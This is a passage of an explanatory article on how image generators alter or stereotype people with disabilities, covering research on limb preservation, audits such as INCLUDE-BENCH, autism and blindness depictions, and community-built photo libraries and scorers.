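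A bigger limitation is that Qi and colleagues don't give the wording of the prompts they used for this comparison. When they later produced the training pictures, their prompts specified which joints could bend and which parts of the prosthesis were rigid. Few people would include that detail when asking for a holiday picture. If the comparison used similar prompts, its preservation rates are probably higher than ordinary users would get.

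The comparison also groups prostheses with residual limbs, so it doesn't show how often an editor would add an arm to a photo like Smith's. It covers only changes of pose. Replacing a background might be safer because the body can stay as it is, while turning a full-length photo into a studio portrait might be riskier.

Qi and colleagues discarded about 62% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures in the full production run, compared with 28% in the earlier comparison, because of visual errors, implausible prostheses or inconsistent bodies. (Elsewhere they put the number removed in the full run at about 10,000, which would be roughly half.) The full run was harder because it deliberately included more rare cases, such as prosthetic elbows, and also extended cropped photos to show half or whole bodies. Three people inspected every picture. Someone editing a photo of themselves has no such team, but can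 compare the result with their own body.

### Ways to keep the body as it is

The simplest fix for editing is to leave the body unchanged unless the user asks to change it. If Smith wants a different background, the editor can redraw only the area outside her body's outline and keep the rest of the original photo.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that local edits preserve much more of a picture than regenerating it does. They compared their tool, which repaints only the part it classifies as abnormal, with a method that extracts the person's pose and regenerates the whole image. Local repainting scored 0.964 and full regeneration 0.668 on a similarity measure where 1 means that CLIP represents the original and edited pictures identically. Their tool would probably give Smith a second hand, but an editor could use the same local repainting to change other parts of her picture and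 leave her arm as it is.

Local editing can't help when the user wants a new pose or different clothes, because the model then has to redraw the body. For these requests, the software needs a way to represent a limb that isn't there. Qi and colleagues extended the usual 17 body points with eight for the ends of residual limbs and six for heels, toes and fingertips. They also labeled each limb joint as biological, prosthetic or absent, so one arm can have a biological elbow, an absent wrist and prosthetic fingertips. An absent joint has no position, so the software no longer has to invent one.

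They also changed the training so that the labels on a limb have to agree with each other. If an arm ends below the elbow, it can't also have a biological wrist. For the end of a residual limb, *r*, the training computes

P = exp(*p*ᵣ/τ) / [exp(*p*ᵣ/τ) + Σ exp(*p*ⱼ/τ)]

where *p*ᵣ is the model's confidence that the end of the residual limb is there, the *p*ⱼ are its confidences in biological joints that the residual limb rules out, and τ is a constant, set to 0.2. The penalty is −log P. Suppose the only conflicting joint is a wrist. If the model is 0.9 confident in both the residual limb and the wrist, P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If its confidence in the wrist falls to 0.1, P rises to 0.98 and the penalty nearly disappears.

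The table shows how a mid-sized model performed on real photos as Qi and colleagues added each improvement. The last row includes both the penalty and extra weight for rare labels.

| Training | Prosthetic joints labelled correctly | Absent joints labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos only | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| Real and generated pictures | 63.3% | 58.5% |
| Both, with the new training objective | 75.5% | 75.8% |

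Generated pictures helped most with the rarest cases, such as prosthetic elbows, where accuracy rose from 30.2% to 50.4%. For absent joints, changing the training objective made much more difference than adding pictures, which suggests that more data won't be enough if training still treats each joint separately. The largest model reached 92.3% for prosthetic joints and 85.9% for absent ones.

These scores measure how well the models recognise limbs, and Qi and colleagues didn't use the models to improve a generator. But an image service could run such a model on the uploaded photo and again on the result. If the left wrist was classified as absent in the photo and biological in the result, and the user hadn't asked for that change, the service could try again or warn the user. At 85.9% accuracy, this check would still miss some added limbs and raise some false alarms.

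Researchers have also adapted 3D body models, which some systems use to guide a generator. A common one, SMPL, represents a person as a mesh of points attached to a tree of joints, in which the wrist depends on the elbow and the elbow on the shoulder. Yamada and colleagues describe two systems that make parts of this tree disappear:

- AJAHR reconstructs a 3D body from a photo. One part of its network decides whether each major limb has an amputation. If it finds one, the system sets the pose values of the affected joint and everything below it to zero, and the mesh beyond that point collapses towards the joint.
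- DreamAble, which Yamada also helped to develop, creates a 3D figure from a written description. It deletes the missing joints from a skeleton, uses that skeleton to guide a diffusion model, and penalises results whose outline doesn't match. The user can also describe clothes and style.

DreamAble is close to what Smith wanted, because it turns a description of a limb difference into a matching body. But it covers only the upper limbs, and both systems can end a limb only at a joint, so neither could reproduce a forearm that ends halfway to the wrist. They also can't represent many of the differences people are born with, such as a hand with small or partly formed fingers.

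An older system, CALA, can match individual bodies more closely because it gives users continuous sliders for the hands, forearms, upper arms and shoulders. These can make one arm shorter or thinner than the other or remove it. However, the user has to adjust many values by hand in 3D modelling software, which takes some expertise. Yamada and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by having a model create a rough body from a description and letting the user correct the end of the limb. They also criticise AJAHR and DreamAble for their lack of user testing and community involvement, which leaves it unknown whether people with limb differences would recognise themselves in the results.

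## Stereotyped depictions: what the audits found

Given the prompt "a disabled person," most of the generators that researchers have audited tend to draw an older person in a wheelchair. The prompt could also describe a teenager with a hearing aid or a bus driver with epilepsy.

Lichtenberg and colleagues explain this with a theory of stereotypes from the economist Pedro Bordalo and his co-authors. In this theory, a stereotype gives too much weight to the features that best distinguish a group from other people. One way to measure how well a feature does so is the ratio

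P(feature | group) / P(feature | everyone else)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of disabled people use a wheelchair and 0.05% of other people do, perhaps because of a broken leg. Wheelchair use is then 120 times as common among disabled people. If 45% of disabled people are over 60, compared with 15% of others, being over 60 is 3 times as common. If 60% wear glasses, compared with 50% of others, wearing glasses is only 1.2 times as common. Someone who imagines the group by its most distinctive features will think of an old person in a wheelchair, although 94% of the disabled people in this example don't use one. Any one picture of an old wheelchair user can be accurate, but such pictures appear too often.

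Captions probably distort training data in the same way, because people are more likely to write "disabled" under a photo of a wheelchair user than under a photo of someone with epilepsy. Guidance, the step that exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, then amplifies the distortion. In an idealised version of guidance, the probability of each picture *x* is proportional to

p(*x*) · [p(*x* | text) / p(*x*)]ʷ

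The brackets contain another ratio of this kind, and *w* is the strength of the guidance. Suppose that 60% of the training photos captioned "disabled" show a wheelchair, while 1% of all training photos do. With *w* = 1, 60% of the pictures generated for "disabled" will show a wheelchair. With *w* = 2, 99.6% will. Real guidance only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a generator could include a wheelchair in almost every picture for "disabled" even if every training caption were true.

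### Wheelchairs in almost every picture

In 2024, Mack published the results of eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated pictures. Participants kept seeing the same reductive figure for each disability, and they worried that the generators would spread existing prejudices. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* summarises their complaints that the people in the pictures often looked sad or lonely and that the assistive device was sometimes easier to see than its user. Participants also objected to how much work it took to write prompts that produced varied results. They sometimes disagreed with each other, and the study discusses the trade-offs this creates for anyone who wants to score how a generator depicts disability.

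Focus groups can identify a problem but can't show how common it is. Tevissen (2024), in *Disability Representations*, asked four generators for "a disabled man" and "a disabled woman". SDXL Turbo, a small open model, produced 2,000 pictures for each prompt and the others produced 50. Human annotators then labelled the pictures.

| Generator | In a wheelchair (man / woman) | Looks over 40 (man / woman) | Looks sad (man / woman) |
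|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo | 99.9% / 99.9% | 98.7% / 61.5% | 52.3% / 9.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 98% / 98% | 92% / 72% | 62% / 40% |
| Midjourney | 100% / 100% | 70% / 54% | 78% / 78% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98% / 100% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 0% |

Nearly all the wheelchairs were manual. Tevissen describes the people as "old", but the annotators applied that label to anyone who looked over 40, so the third column is weaker evidence of old age than the label suggests.

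DALL·E 3 drew younger people who never looked sad, and often made them exaggeratedly strong. Tevissen suspects that OpenAI was adding hidden text to the prompts, and asks whether replacing one bias with another is a solution. If the suspicion is right, the added text changed people's age and mood but left nearly all of them in wheelchairs.

Other impairments have their own clichés. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, followed up the focus groups with software that lists the objects in a picture. The prompt "a person with a disability" produced a wheelchair nearly 100% of the time. "Cerebral palsy" mostly produced young boys, and "chronic illness" often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People with "a limb difference" typically wore shorts that exposed the limb, and some held branch-like sticks that may have been attempts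 at crutches.

Abdel Magid and colleagues could change the results with negative prompting, which replaces the empty text in the guidance formula with something to avoid, such as "wheelchair". Guidance then pushes the picture away from wheelchairs. But the negative prompt doesn't specify what to draw instead, so the picture may not show anyone with a visible disability.

Later evidence on DALL·E 3 is mixed. In a 2025 master's thesis, *Disability Portrayals in Artificial Intelligence Text-to-Image Generation*, Ertman generated 50 pictures of a "person with a disability" and found a wide range of disabilities. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (July 2025) used almost the same prompt but concluded that DALL·E 3 defaulted to mobility impairments. That study generated 100 pictures for each of four prompts and used CLIP to measure how similar the pictures of "a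 person with a disability" were to those of people with particular impairments.

| Compared with pictures of | SDXL | DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A person with mobility impairment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| A blind person | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A deaf person | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The two results are compatible, because a set of images can show mobility impairments most often and still include many other impairments. DALL·E 3's similarity scores were more spread out than SDXL's, as one would expect from a more varied set. The scores are a crude measure, though, because CLIP similarity depends on lighting and backgrounds as well as on wheelchairs.

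The largest audit is INCLUDE-BENCH, which Lichtenberg and colleagues published in July 2026. They tested 15 open models and two commercial ones, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Each prompt described a person, either without mentioning an impairment or as disabled, impaired, mobility impaired, blind, deaf, deafblind or mute. Eight prompts contained nothing else, 96 added an age, gender or race, 96 added a place such as a museum, and 152 added an activity such as reading a book. Each of the 17 models generated 20 pictures for each of the 352 prompts, for a total of 119,680.

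Lichtenberg and colleagues found that "disabled" and "mobility impaired" mostly produced wheelchairs in every model. Based on the sizes of the two wheelchair clusters and their mix of prompts, about 81% of the pictures for "mobility impaired" and 73% of those for "disabled" fell into these clusters, but only 15% of those for "impaired". These shares only roughly estimate how often wheelchairs appeared, because a few pictures in the clusters may not show one and other clusters may contain some that do. The figure for "disabled" is lower than Tevissen's, perhaps because most of the INCLUDE-BENCH prompts also specified an activity or a place. Google and OpenAI have since released new image models, so the audit doesn't show how their current ones behave.

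### Age, race and gender

Lichtenberg and colleagues had a vision-language model label the apparent age, gender and race of each person in these pictures. For each combination of labels, they divided its frequency in pictures whose prompt mentioned a given impairment by its frequency in pictures whose prompt mentioned none. A ratio of 1 means that mentioning the impairment made no difference to how often the combination appeared. The table shows some of the most common combinations.

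| | Disabled | Mobility impaired | Blind | Mute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old white women | 11.40 | 19.62 | 5.45 | 0.92 |
| Old white men | 7.50 | 9.37 | 7.19 | 1.83 |
| Old Asian men | 3.09 | 2.91 | 5.49 | 2.97 |
| Young white women | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Young Asian men | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The ratios are easy to misread as shares. If old white women make up 1% of the people in pictures without an impairment, a ratio of 11.40 means they make up about 11% of the people in pictures for "disabled".

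Some of the age difference reflects reality, because disability becomes more common as people get older. But age can't explain why the word "disabled" made old white men 7.5 times as common in the images and old Asian men only about 3 times as common. If the generator had reflected only the rise in disability with age, both groups would have increased by similar factors.

The wheelchair pictures also showed men and women in different settings. Men dominated a cluster associated with commuting, parks and sport, while women dominated one associated with homes, cafés and cleaning. Another cluster, of women cooking and feeding babies, included many pictures from prompts that mentioned no impairment, so the generators seem to apply their usual gender stereotypes to disabled people too.

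### Autism and mental illness

INCLUDE-BENCH doesn't cover cognitive and intellectual disabilities. The best evidence on a condition with few visible signs concerns autism. In *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum*, Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues (2025) gave image generators 53 prompts about autism, chosen with help from an autistic team member. They repeated the test with newer models, in most cases about a year later, and added 53 control prompts. For example, the control for "Create an image of an autistic person" was "Create an image of a person".

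Coders checked each picture for ten themes that autistic people have criticised as stereotypes. The themes included puzzle pieces, the colour blue, isolation, blank or negative emotions, an altered head or brain, and people who were mostly children, mostly male or mostly white. A picture's score was the number of themes it contained.

Newer models did no better overall. The mean of the five before-and-after comparisons hardly changed, from 3.36 to 3.33. Stable Diffusion's average fell from 3.92 to 2.74, but DALL·E's rose from 2.91 to 3.53. Medical themes were almost absent, although they are common in media coverage of autism.

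The autism pictures scored much higher than the controls in every model, and puzzle pieces rarely appeared when the prompts didn't mention autism. The scores need this comparison because white people, males and the colour blue appear in all sorts of pictures, and 220 of the 265 control pictures contained at least one of the ten themes.

The number of males is less clearly a stereotype. The pictures showed 281 males and 86 females, about 3.3 to 1, and clinicians diagnose autism three to four times as often in males. Wodziński and colleagues attribute the clinical ratio to biased diagnosis. If so, a generator that matches the diagnoses repeats that bias; otherwise, their method counts an accurate feature as a stereotype.

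When a prompt asked for a depiction of autism "without using a puzzle theme", every model except Janus still drew puzzle pieces. Wodziński and colleagues suggest that the word "puzzle" had a stronger effect than "without". Negative prompting may work better because the unwanted word goes into a separate input.

Pictures of mental illness tend to be gloomy. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* examined pictures of people with depression, bipolar disorder or an anxiety disorder, 300 from SDXL and 300 from DALL·E 3. Software classified the mood as negative in 99.3% of SDXL's pictures and 88% of DALL·E 3's. But when three human raters compared pairs of pictures, they chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. The researchers think the software relied on faces and missed the dark rooms and lonely postures that people noticed.

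The raters also compared these pictures with pictures of people with physical or sensory impairments. They judged the mental illness picture more negative in 46 of 48 comparisons for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3, a difference that could be due to chance. The software found negative moods more often for mental illness, by 65 percentage points with SDXL but only 25 with DALL·E 3. The gap was therefore smaller for DALL·E 3 on both measures, contrary to the researchers' suggestion that its stronger measures against bias may have widened it.

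Some sadness is reasonable in a picture of depression, and some users want it. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder who rejected a peaceful picture because it didn't show the anger and sleeplessness she lived with. She kept trying until she got one that did. An automatic checker then warned her that the picture invited pity, and she disagreed. A rule against sad pictures of disabled people would have prevented her from making it.

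### Doctors, patients and judgements of competence

Stereotypes also affect which roles disabled people play. Ertman asked DALL·E 3 for 50 pictures each of a "patient with a disability" and a "doctor with a disability". All the patients were disabled, and 70% of the pictures showed a physical disability. The doctors were disabled in 92% of the pictures. Of these, 94% had a physical disability and 6% a sensory one, while none had a cognitive, developmental or mental disability. The doctors' disabilities were much less varied than those in the pictures for "person with a disability". Some of this narrowing may be because certain disabilities, such as dyslexia, aren't visible in a picture.

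Ertman's last prompt asked for a "doctor with a disability and a patient without a disability". The doctor wasn't disabled in 64% of the pictures, and the patient was disabled in 70%. These results look like a strong stereotype that disabled people receive care and don't give it, but they could also arise because image generators often attach a description to the wrong person when a prompt contains two people. If a model gave the disability to one of the two at random, it would get the doctor wrong in about half the pictures, and the chance of it doing so in at least 32 of 50 would be about 3%. Testing the reverse prompt, with a disabled patient and a non-disabled doctor, would separate the two explanations. If DALL·E 3 depicted that pair correctly nearly every time, the error would clearly depend on the roles.

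Lichtenberg and colleagues tried to measure such assumptions directly with the stereotype content model, a theory from social psychology that people judge groups by warmth (whether they seem friendly and trustworthy) and competence (whether they seem capable). In surveys, people tend to rate disabled people higher on warmth than on competence, a pattern consistent with pity.

To score a picture for competence, Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIP to convert words such as "confident" and "smart" into vectors and averaged them. They did the same with words such as "lazy" and "ignorant", and calculated the direction from the negative average to the positive one:

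**δ** = (**z̄**₊ − **z̄**₋) / ‖**z̄**₊ − **z̄**₋‖

The picture's score is the dot product **I** · **δ**, where **I** is the picture's vector. The score is higher when the picture lies further towards the positive words. Warmth is scored the same way, with words such as "friendly" and "selfish".

Pictures for "mobility impaired", "disabled" and "impaired" ranked lowest on both warmth and competence, and pictures without an impairment ranked highest on competence. Pictures for blind, deaf, deafblind and mute people fell in between. The low warmth is surprising because the surveys would predict high warmth for disabled people. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that it resembles the results of implicit tests, which are designed to detect attitudes that people don't admit to. Adding an activity or a place to the prompt raised both scores for the three lowest groups, and activities raised competence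 the most. Asking for a disabled person doing something may therefore produce a less condescending picture than asking for "a disabled person".

These scores may reflect CLIP's own associations rather than what the pictures show. A confident executive in a wheelchair could score low on competence if CLIP associates wheelchairs with weakness, even if no human viewer would think less of her. Researchers could test this by scoring two versions of the same portrait, one with an office chair and one with a wheelchair. If the wheelchair version scored lower, CLIP would be responsible for at least part of the result.

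### Whether recognisable pictures have to look alike

Lichtenberg and colleagues also report a trade-off between recognisability and variety, in which the pictures that best match a prompt about disability are the most alike. They measure the match with CLIPScore, the product of CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text. For variety they use the Vendi score. CLIP calculates the similarity of every pair of pictures, and these similarities form a square table **K** with a row and a column for each of the *n* pictures. The score is

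VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of **K**/*n*. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue gives the share of the set that belongs to one distinct kind of picture. If all the pictures are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If the pictures have nothing in common, the score is *n*. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of 1.22, while a similarity of 0.5 gives 1.75. The Vendi score therefore works as an estimate of how many different kinds of picture a set contains.

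Of the ten clusters in INCLUDE-BENCH, the two with wheelchairs had the highest CLIPScores (0.24 and 0.22), which measure how well pictures match their text, and the lowest Vendi scores (both 1.96), which measure variety. Across all ten clusters, the correlation between the two scores is only about −0.15. Without the wheelchair clusters, it is about +0.8, so clusters with a better match tended to have more variety. The trade-off between match and variety therefore seems mainly limited to wheelchair pictures, though eight clusters are too few for a firm conclusion, and sorting pictures by similarity limits how varied each cluster can be.

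Even for wheelchairs, the high CLIPScores may be circular. Like image generators, CLIP learned from captioned web photos, so it may have learned the same stereotype. If so, it would give a wheelchair picture a high score for "disabled" and an equally accurate picture of a deaf woman signing to a colleague a low one. Stereotyped pictures would then score highest largely because CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits the stereotype.

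A fair test would use real photos of disabled people whose impairments are known. If CLIP matched the word "disabled" to wheelchair users much better than to people with other impairments, the score itself would be biased toward the stereotype. People could also look at the generated pictures and say what they recognise. No disabled people rated the pictures in INCLUDE-BENCH, a limitation that Lichtenberg and colleagues acknowledge and plan to correct. Another possible remedy is to train scorers on a community's own ratings.

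The circularity matters in practice if a company uses CLIPScore to choose pictures. Suppose 30% of a generator's drafts for "a disabled person" show a wheelchair, and CLIP always scores those drafts highest. A service that makes four drafts and shows the user only the highest-scoring one would show a wheelchair 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so users would see less of the variety in the generator's drafts.

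### How to draw a blind person

People who use these pictures still care whether the disability is recognisable. Mack and colleagues asked 103 people, 35 of them disabled, to imagine needing pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities. Many wanted the person to "look disabled", and for some nothing else mattered. Among the pictures without stereotypes, the lowest-rated showed a person with bipolar disorder in a grocery shop, and the main complaint was that the person didn't look disabled enough.

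A one-page guide to stereotypes made participants somewhat less willing to use stereotyped pictures. Among those who saw only the guide, the average willingness rating fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale. Automatic warnings about individual pictures had no measurable effect. Some participants recognised that a picture was stereotyped but were still happy to use it because the stereotype made the disability clear.

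The dilemma is particularly clear with blindness. Most viewers won't know that a woman in a picture is blind if it shows no cane, dark glasses or guide dog, but a generator that includes one of them in every picture of a blind woman repeats a cliché.

In INCLUDE-BENCH, about 35% of the pictures for "blind" fell into a cluster whose captions often mentioned blindfolds. A blindfold makes the intended meaning obvious, but it is what a sighted person wears to imitate blindness. Two disabled participants in the study by Mack and colleagues lowered their rating of a blindfold picture from 7 to 1 after learning about the stereotype. A non-disabled participant who had also seen the explanations still took the blindfold as a sign that the woman was blind. Generators should therefore leave blindfolds out unless the user asks for one.

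Many blind people use white canes or guide dogs, so a single picture with a cane does no harm. The stereotype arises when nearly all pictures of blind people look the same, so the remedy is variety across many pictures. Much of that variety can come from the scene. A blind woman crossing a road probably has a cane or a dog with her. At her desk, the cane may be folded in a drawer, and a braille display or headphones might be the only sign that she is blind. The generator would then include a device only when she would be using it.

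Some actions also show blindness without any device, but generators may fail to depict them. One participant used to do nails for a blind client, who had told her that blind people can tell when a glass is full by putting a finger inside it. She asked for a "blind woman pouring a glass of milk" and then described the finger explicitly. None of her five attempts showed it, and she eventually wondered whether "maybe it's not a thing." Such a picture would have answered the dilemma well, because it would show a blind woman doing something ordinary in a way that sighted people rarely do. A sighted viewer might not understand the gesture, though, so even this picture could need a caption.

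A picture with a caption doesn't have to show that someone is blind. A company that introduces a blind accountant on its website can mention her blindness in the text, if she wants it mentioned, and use an ordinary portrait. A poster that welcomes guide dogs needs to show one. If the prompt doesn't reveal the purpose, a chat-based service could draw the woman at her desk without a cane and offer to add one. Without that offer, the user might reasonably think the generator had ignored the word "blind".

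Autism has no visible sign comparable to a blind person's white cane. Wodziński and colleagues doubt that a generator can make a person recognisably autistic without stereotypes, because viewers recognise autism in pictures by reductive signs such as the puzzle piece. They argue that expecting a visible sign is part of the problem. For a poster about autistic people at work, an accurate picture would show someone at work, and the word "autistic" would have to be in the text.

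## Who decides what a good depiction is

Whether a picture of a blind woman should include a white cane is partly a question of taste and politics. Developers mostly decide this now, through the training photos they collect and the automatic scores they rely on. Many researchers and disability organisations would rather leave the decision to the people depicted. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and three other institutions, uses the term "preferred representation" for how a particular community itself wishes to be portrayed. The community is a defined group, such as the members of an American organisation of people with dwarfism, rather than disabled people in general.

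### Why communities might have the best claim

A picture can be accurate and still be bad. A generator might draw a braille device perfectly but show it alone on a table. A representative of a Kenyan organisation for blind people wanted to see a learner's hands on the device, in a Kenyan classroom, with sighted pupils alongside. He would rate such a picture highly even if the device had small errors.

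The next premise is that outsiders often lack the knowledge to judge a depiction. In a generated picture of a student on a stool at a blackboard, a woman who represents Kenyans of short stature noticed that the student looked like a young child and that the stool would be easy to fall off, because it lacked the second step that her members' stools have. In Mack and colleagues' study of stereotype warnings, a non-disabled participant said they didn't know whether anything like the device pictured on a deaf person's head existed.

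Communities also live with the consequences of how they are depicted. Some Kenyans think there is little point in educating blind children because few jobs will be open to them. Pictures of blind students and professionals could weaken that belief, while pictures of blind people begging could strengthen it. A community's knowledge only gives developers a reason to ask for its advice, but if bad pictures harm the community, it has some claim to make the decision. The American organisation's representative told Thieme and colleagues that "we are very used to things being decided for us".

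Finally, communities want different things. The Kenyan organisation prefers the term "people of short stature" and wanted pictures of leaders, such as politicians, and of the traditional dress of the country's 42 tribes. Its American counterpart prefers "people with dwarfism" and wanted families, celebrations and ordinary jobs. A single standard for depicting dwarfism would override the preferences of at least one of these organisations.

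If these premises are true, each community should set its own standard, and developers should test their generators against it. But the argument also depends on each community having a view that someone can find out and write down. Microsoft's work with these organisations is the most detailed attempt to do so.

### Three libraries of 400 photographs

Microsoft chose blindness and dwarfism after an internal review. Two disability experts examined the pictures that an off-the-shelf image service produced for 662 prompts covering about ten types of disability. Of these, 612 were benign and 50 were adversarial, designed to provoke bad results. Defects were more common for dwarfism and for blindness and low vision than for the other types. Thieme and colleagues don't give the defect rates, so the review explains why Microsoft chose these communities but doesn't show how often pictures of them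 had defects.

Each of the three organisations signed a contract that included payment. A project lead from each then worked three days a week for three months to build a Community Library, a collection of 400 real photographs that shows how the community wants to appear. The process had five steps:

1. The lead chose about ten photos that represented the community well and explained each choice. The researchers began with photos because, when they tried asking colleagues for a community's values, the answers were too abstract to picture.
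2. From these photos, the lead developed a few main themes and laid them out as a magazine with a cover and feature pages. This encouraged leads to consider how outsiders would see the pictures. For example, the American lead re-cropped a photo of entertainers with dwarfism to include their audience, who were also members of the community, because the performers on their own might have looked exploited.
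3. The lead consulted other members and revised the themes.
4. The organisation collected the photographs from donations, its archives and new shoots, and sorted them into themes and sub-themes, with a target of about 20 photos in each sub-theme.
5. For each photo, the lead wrote down why it was a good representation and marked up to five important people or objects. The language model GPT-4o then used the photo and the explanation to write a prompt for image generators.

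Collecting the photos sometimes changed a lead's view. The Kenyan lead for blindness had assumed that blind people didn't farm, but he met many blind farmers on visits to rural areas and added farming as a sub-theme. He found only 13 photos of farming and seven of jobs in the digital economy, though both subjects mattered to him. Consent was another obstacle. The American organisation wanted children in its library, and it avoided needing guardians' permission by asking adult members to donate photos from their own childhoods.

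### Whose view a library records

Members of the same community can disagree about what a good depiction is. At a workshop in Nairobi, blind city residents worried that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes, but they also recognised that leaving out rural people would silence them. The lead proposed asking rural members and holding a second workshop if the dispute continued, because he preferred a broad compromise to one side imposing its idea of a positive picture. The farmers he later met strengthened the case for rural pictures, which the library now includes. A vote at the first workshop could easily have excluded these pictures, because nobody from the countryside was there.

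Each organisation's initial consultation left out some groups:

| Organisation | Size | Members consulted | Groups missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision people, Kenya | Over 3,000 learners | 16, all based in Nairobi | Rural members, younger children and students |
| People of short stature, Kenya | Over 600 members | 57, from several regions | Older members |
| People with dwarfism, United States | Over 7,500 members | 5 board members, then 18 board members and committee chairs | The LGBTQ group, the inclusion director and the young adults' coordinator |

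The Kenyan organisation for blind people later consulted more than 50 others on field trips in urban and rural areas. The American organisation consulted only its own office-holders. Many of its members are relatives of average height, so its view isn't purely that of people with dwarfism.

An organisation's purpose can also shape its library. The Kenyan organisation for blind people exists to promote education and assistive technology, and both are central themes of its library. A blind shopkeeper who left school at twelve might have chosen different themes.

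Thieme and colleagues reply that no form of participation is perfectly inclusive. Organisations have a defined membership and established ways of settling disputes, which anonymous online annotators lack. This is a good reason to prefer organisations, but it doesn't show that most members agree with their organisation's lead. An organisation could find out by showing a random sample of members a mix of photos from the library and photos the lead rejected, and asking which they prefer.

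Another objection is that flattering pictures may hide hardship. The researchers asked leads only for good representations, partly to spare them from dwelling on insulting ones. When they asked the American lead whether generated pictures should show people with dwarfism as fully accepted, she was open to the idea but didn't want only "rainbows and unicorns and sunshine". She said she would feel validated if some pictures still showed "separation staring", her term for average-height people gawking at people with dwarfism. Similarly, the most useful picture for a campaign for accessible railway stations may be of a wheelchair user stuck at the bottom of the stairs.

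The prompts written from the libraries also tend to be upbeat. One describes a visually impaired person "confidently navigating a narrow, wet street with a white cane". Stella Young, who objected to disabled people being praised for no particular achievement, might have questioned the word "confidently" in a description of someone walking down a street. GPT-4o wrote the prompts from the leads' explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of this tone came from the communities and how much from the language model.

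The last objection is that an individual may want something different from the community. Thieme and colleagues studied how a community wants outsiders to see it, which they distinguish from how a person wants to appear. They review earlier research on avatars, which found that some people treat disability as a core part of their identity and others play it down, sometimes depending on the occasion. A community's preferences are therefore most useful when the prompt leaves the choice open, and are a poor reason to overrule a woman with dwarfism who describes how she wants her portrait to look.

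### One person's ratings as an automatic score

A community can't be asked about every generated picture, so the Microsoft team and its partners built Community Scorers, models that predict how a particular community would rate a picture. They took 100 prompts from each library, added details such as the country, and ran the prompts through three generators: Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. The project lead then rated the pictures, about 300 per community, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

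The researchers asked for one overall rating because the leads found more detailed judgements difficult. For instance, the leads couldn't say consistently whether making an adult with dwarfism look like a child was worse than leaving out the dwarfism. They also struggled to judge representation separately from image quality when the quality was poor.

For each community, the researchers then fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on 70% of the ratings and used the rest to choose the best version. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a narrow task. For a picture *x*, a prompt *p* and the lead's rating *r*, the penalty was

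−log P(*r* | *x*, *p*)

where P is the probability the model gives to that rating. The penalty shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the rating the lead actually gave. Training took less than four hours on one graphics processor, so the community's time is by far the larger cost.

To test the scorers, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each disability, such as "A blind cowboy riding on the plain", and the same leads rated 90 to 120 new pictures per community. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two raters order pairs of pictures. Ignoring ties,

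τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 is what guessing would give on average.

| Method | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
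| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its text, is barely better than guessing here. A τ of 0.50 means the American scorer ranked about 75% of pairs in the same order as the lead, while a τ of 0.22 corresponds to only about 61%. All three scorers did significantly better than the same model before it was fine-tuned on the ratings.

The Community Scorer's advantage over LLaVAScore, in which a vision-language model judges how well a picture fits its prompt, is less certain. The p-values were 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03, all above the threshold of about 0.017 after correcting for three comparisons. For blind people in Kenya, the best alternative was CAIRe, a measure of cultural relevance, which scored 0.17, and the Community Scorer led it by only 0.05. Larger test sets might confirm the advantage over LLaVAScore, but a developer who can't work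 with every community could reasonably use LLaVAScore in the meantime.

The researchers also used the scorers as filters, keeping only pictures with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. The model without fine-tuning let through 95–100% of the pictures the leads had rated as bad (1 or 2), so it was almost the same as having no filter. The Community Scorers let through 20–50% of the bad pictures and kept 69–90% of the good ones (4 or 5). If a generator made equal numbers of good and bad pictures, 18–42% of those that passed the filter would be bad. This is an improvement, but it isn't enough for a service that shows users whatever passes.

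Each scorer also depends on a single rater. The researchers defend this by saying that the leads had spent months building agreement in their communities and so had the authority to speak for them. But when the lead for blindness in Kenya rated some of the pictures again six months later, the agreement between the two rounds was 0.54 on quadratic weighted kappa. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large differences count more than small ones. The scorer's agreement with the lead on new pictures was 0.24.

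Most of the lead's changes were only one point. The researchers think he made them because he had become more observant. In several cases, he noticed a blindfold or an implausible guide dog that he had missed the first time. If they are right, the scorer was trained partly on ratings that the lead would now correct. Having several members rate the same pictures would reveal such mistakes and show where the community really disagrees.

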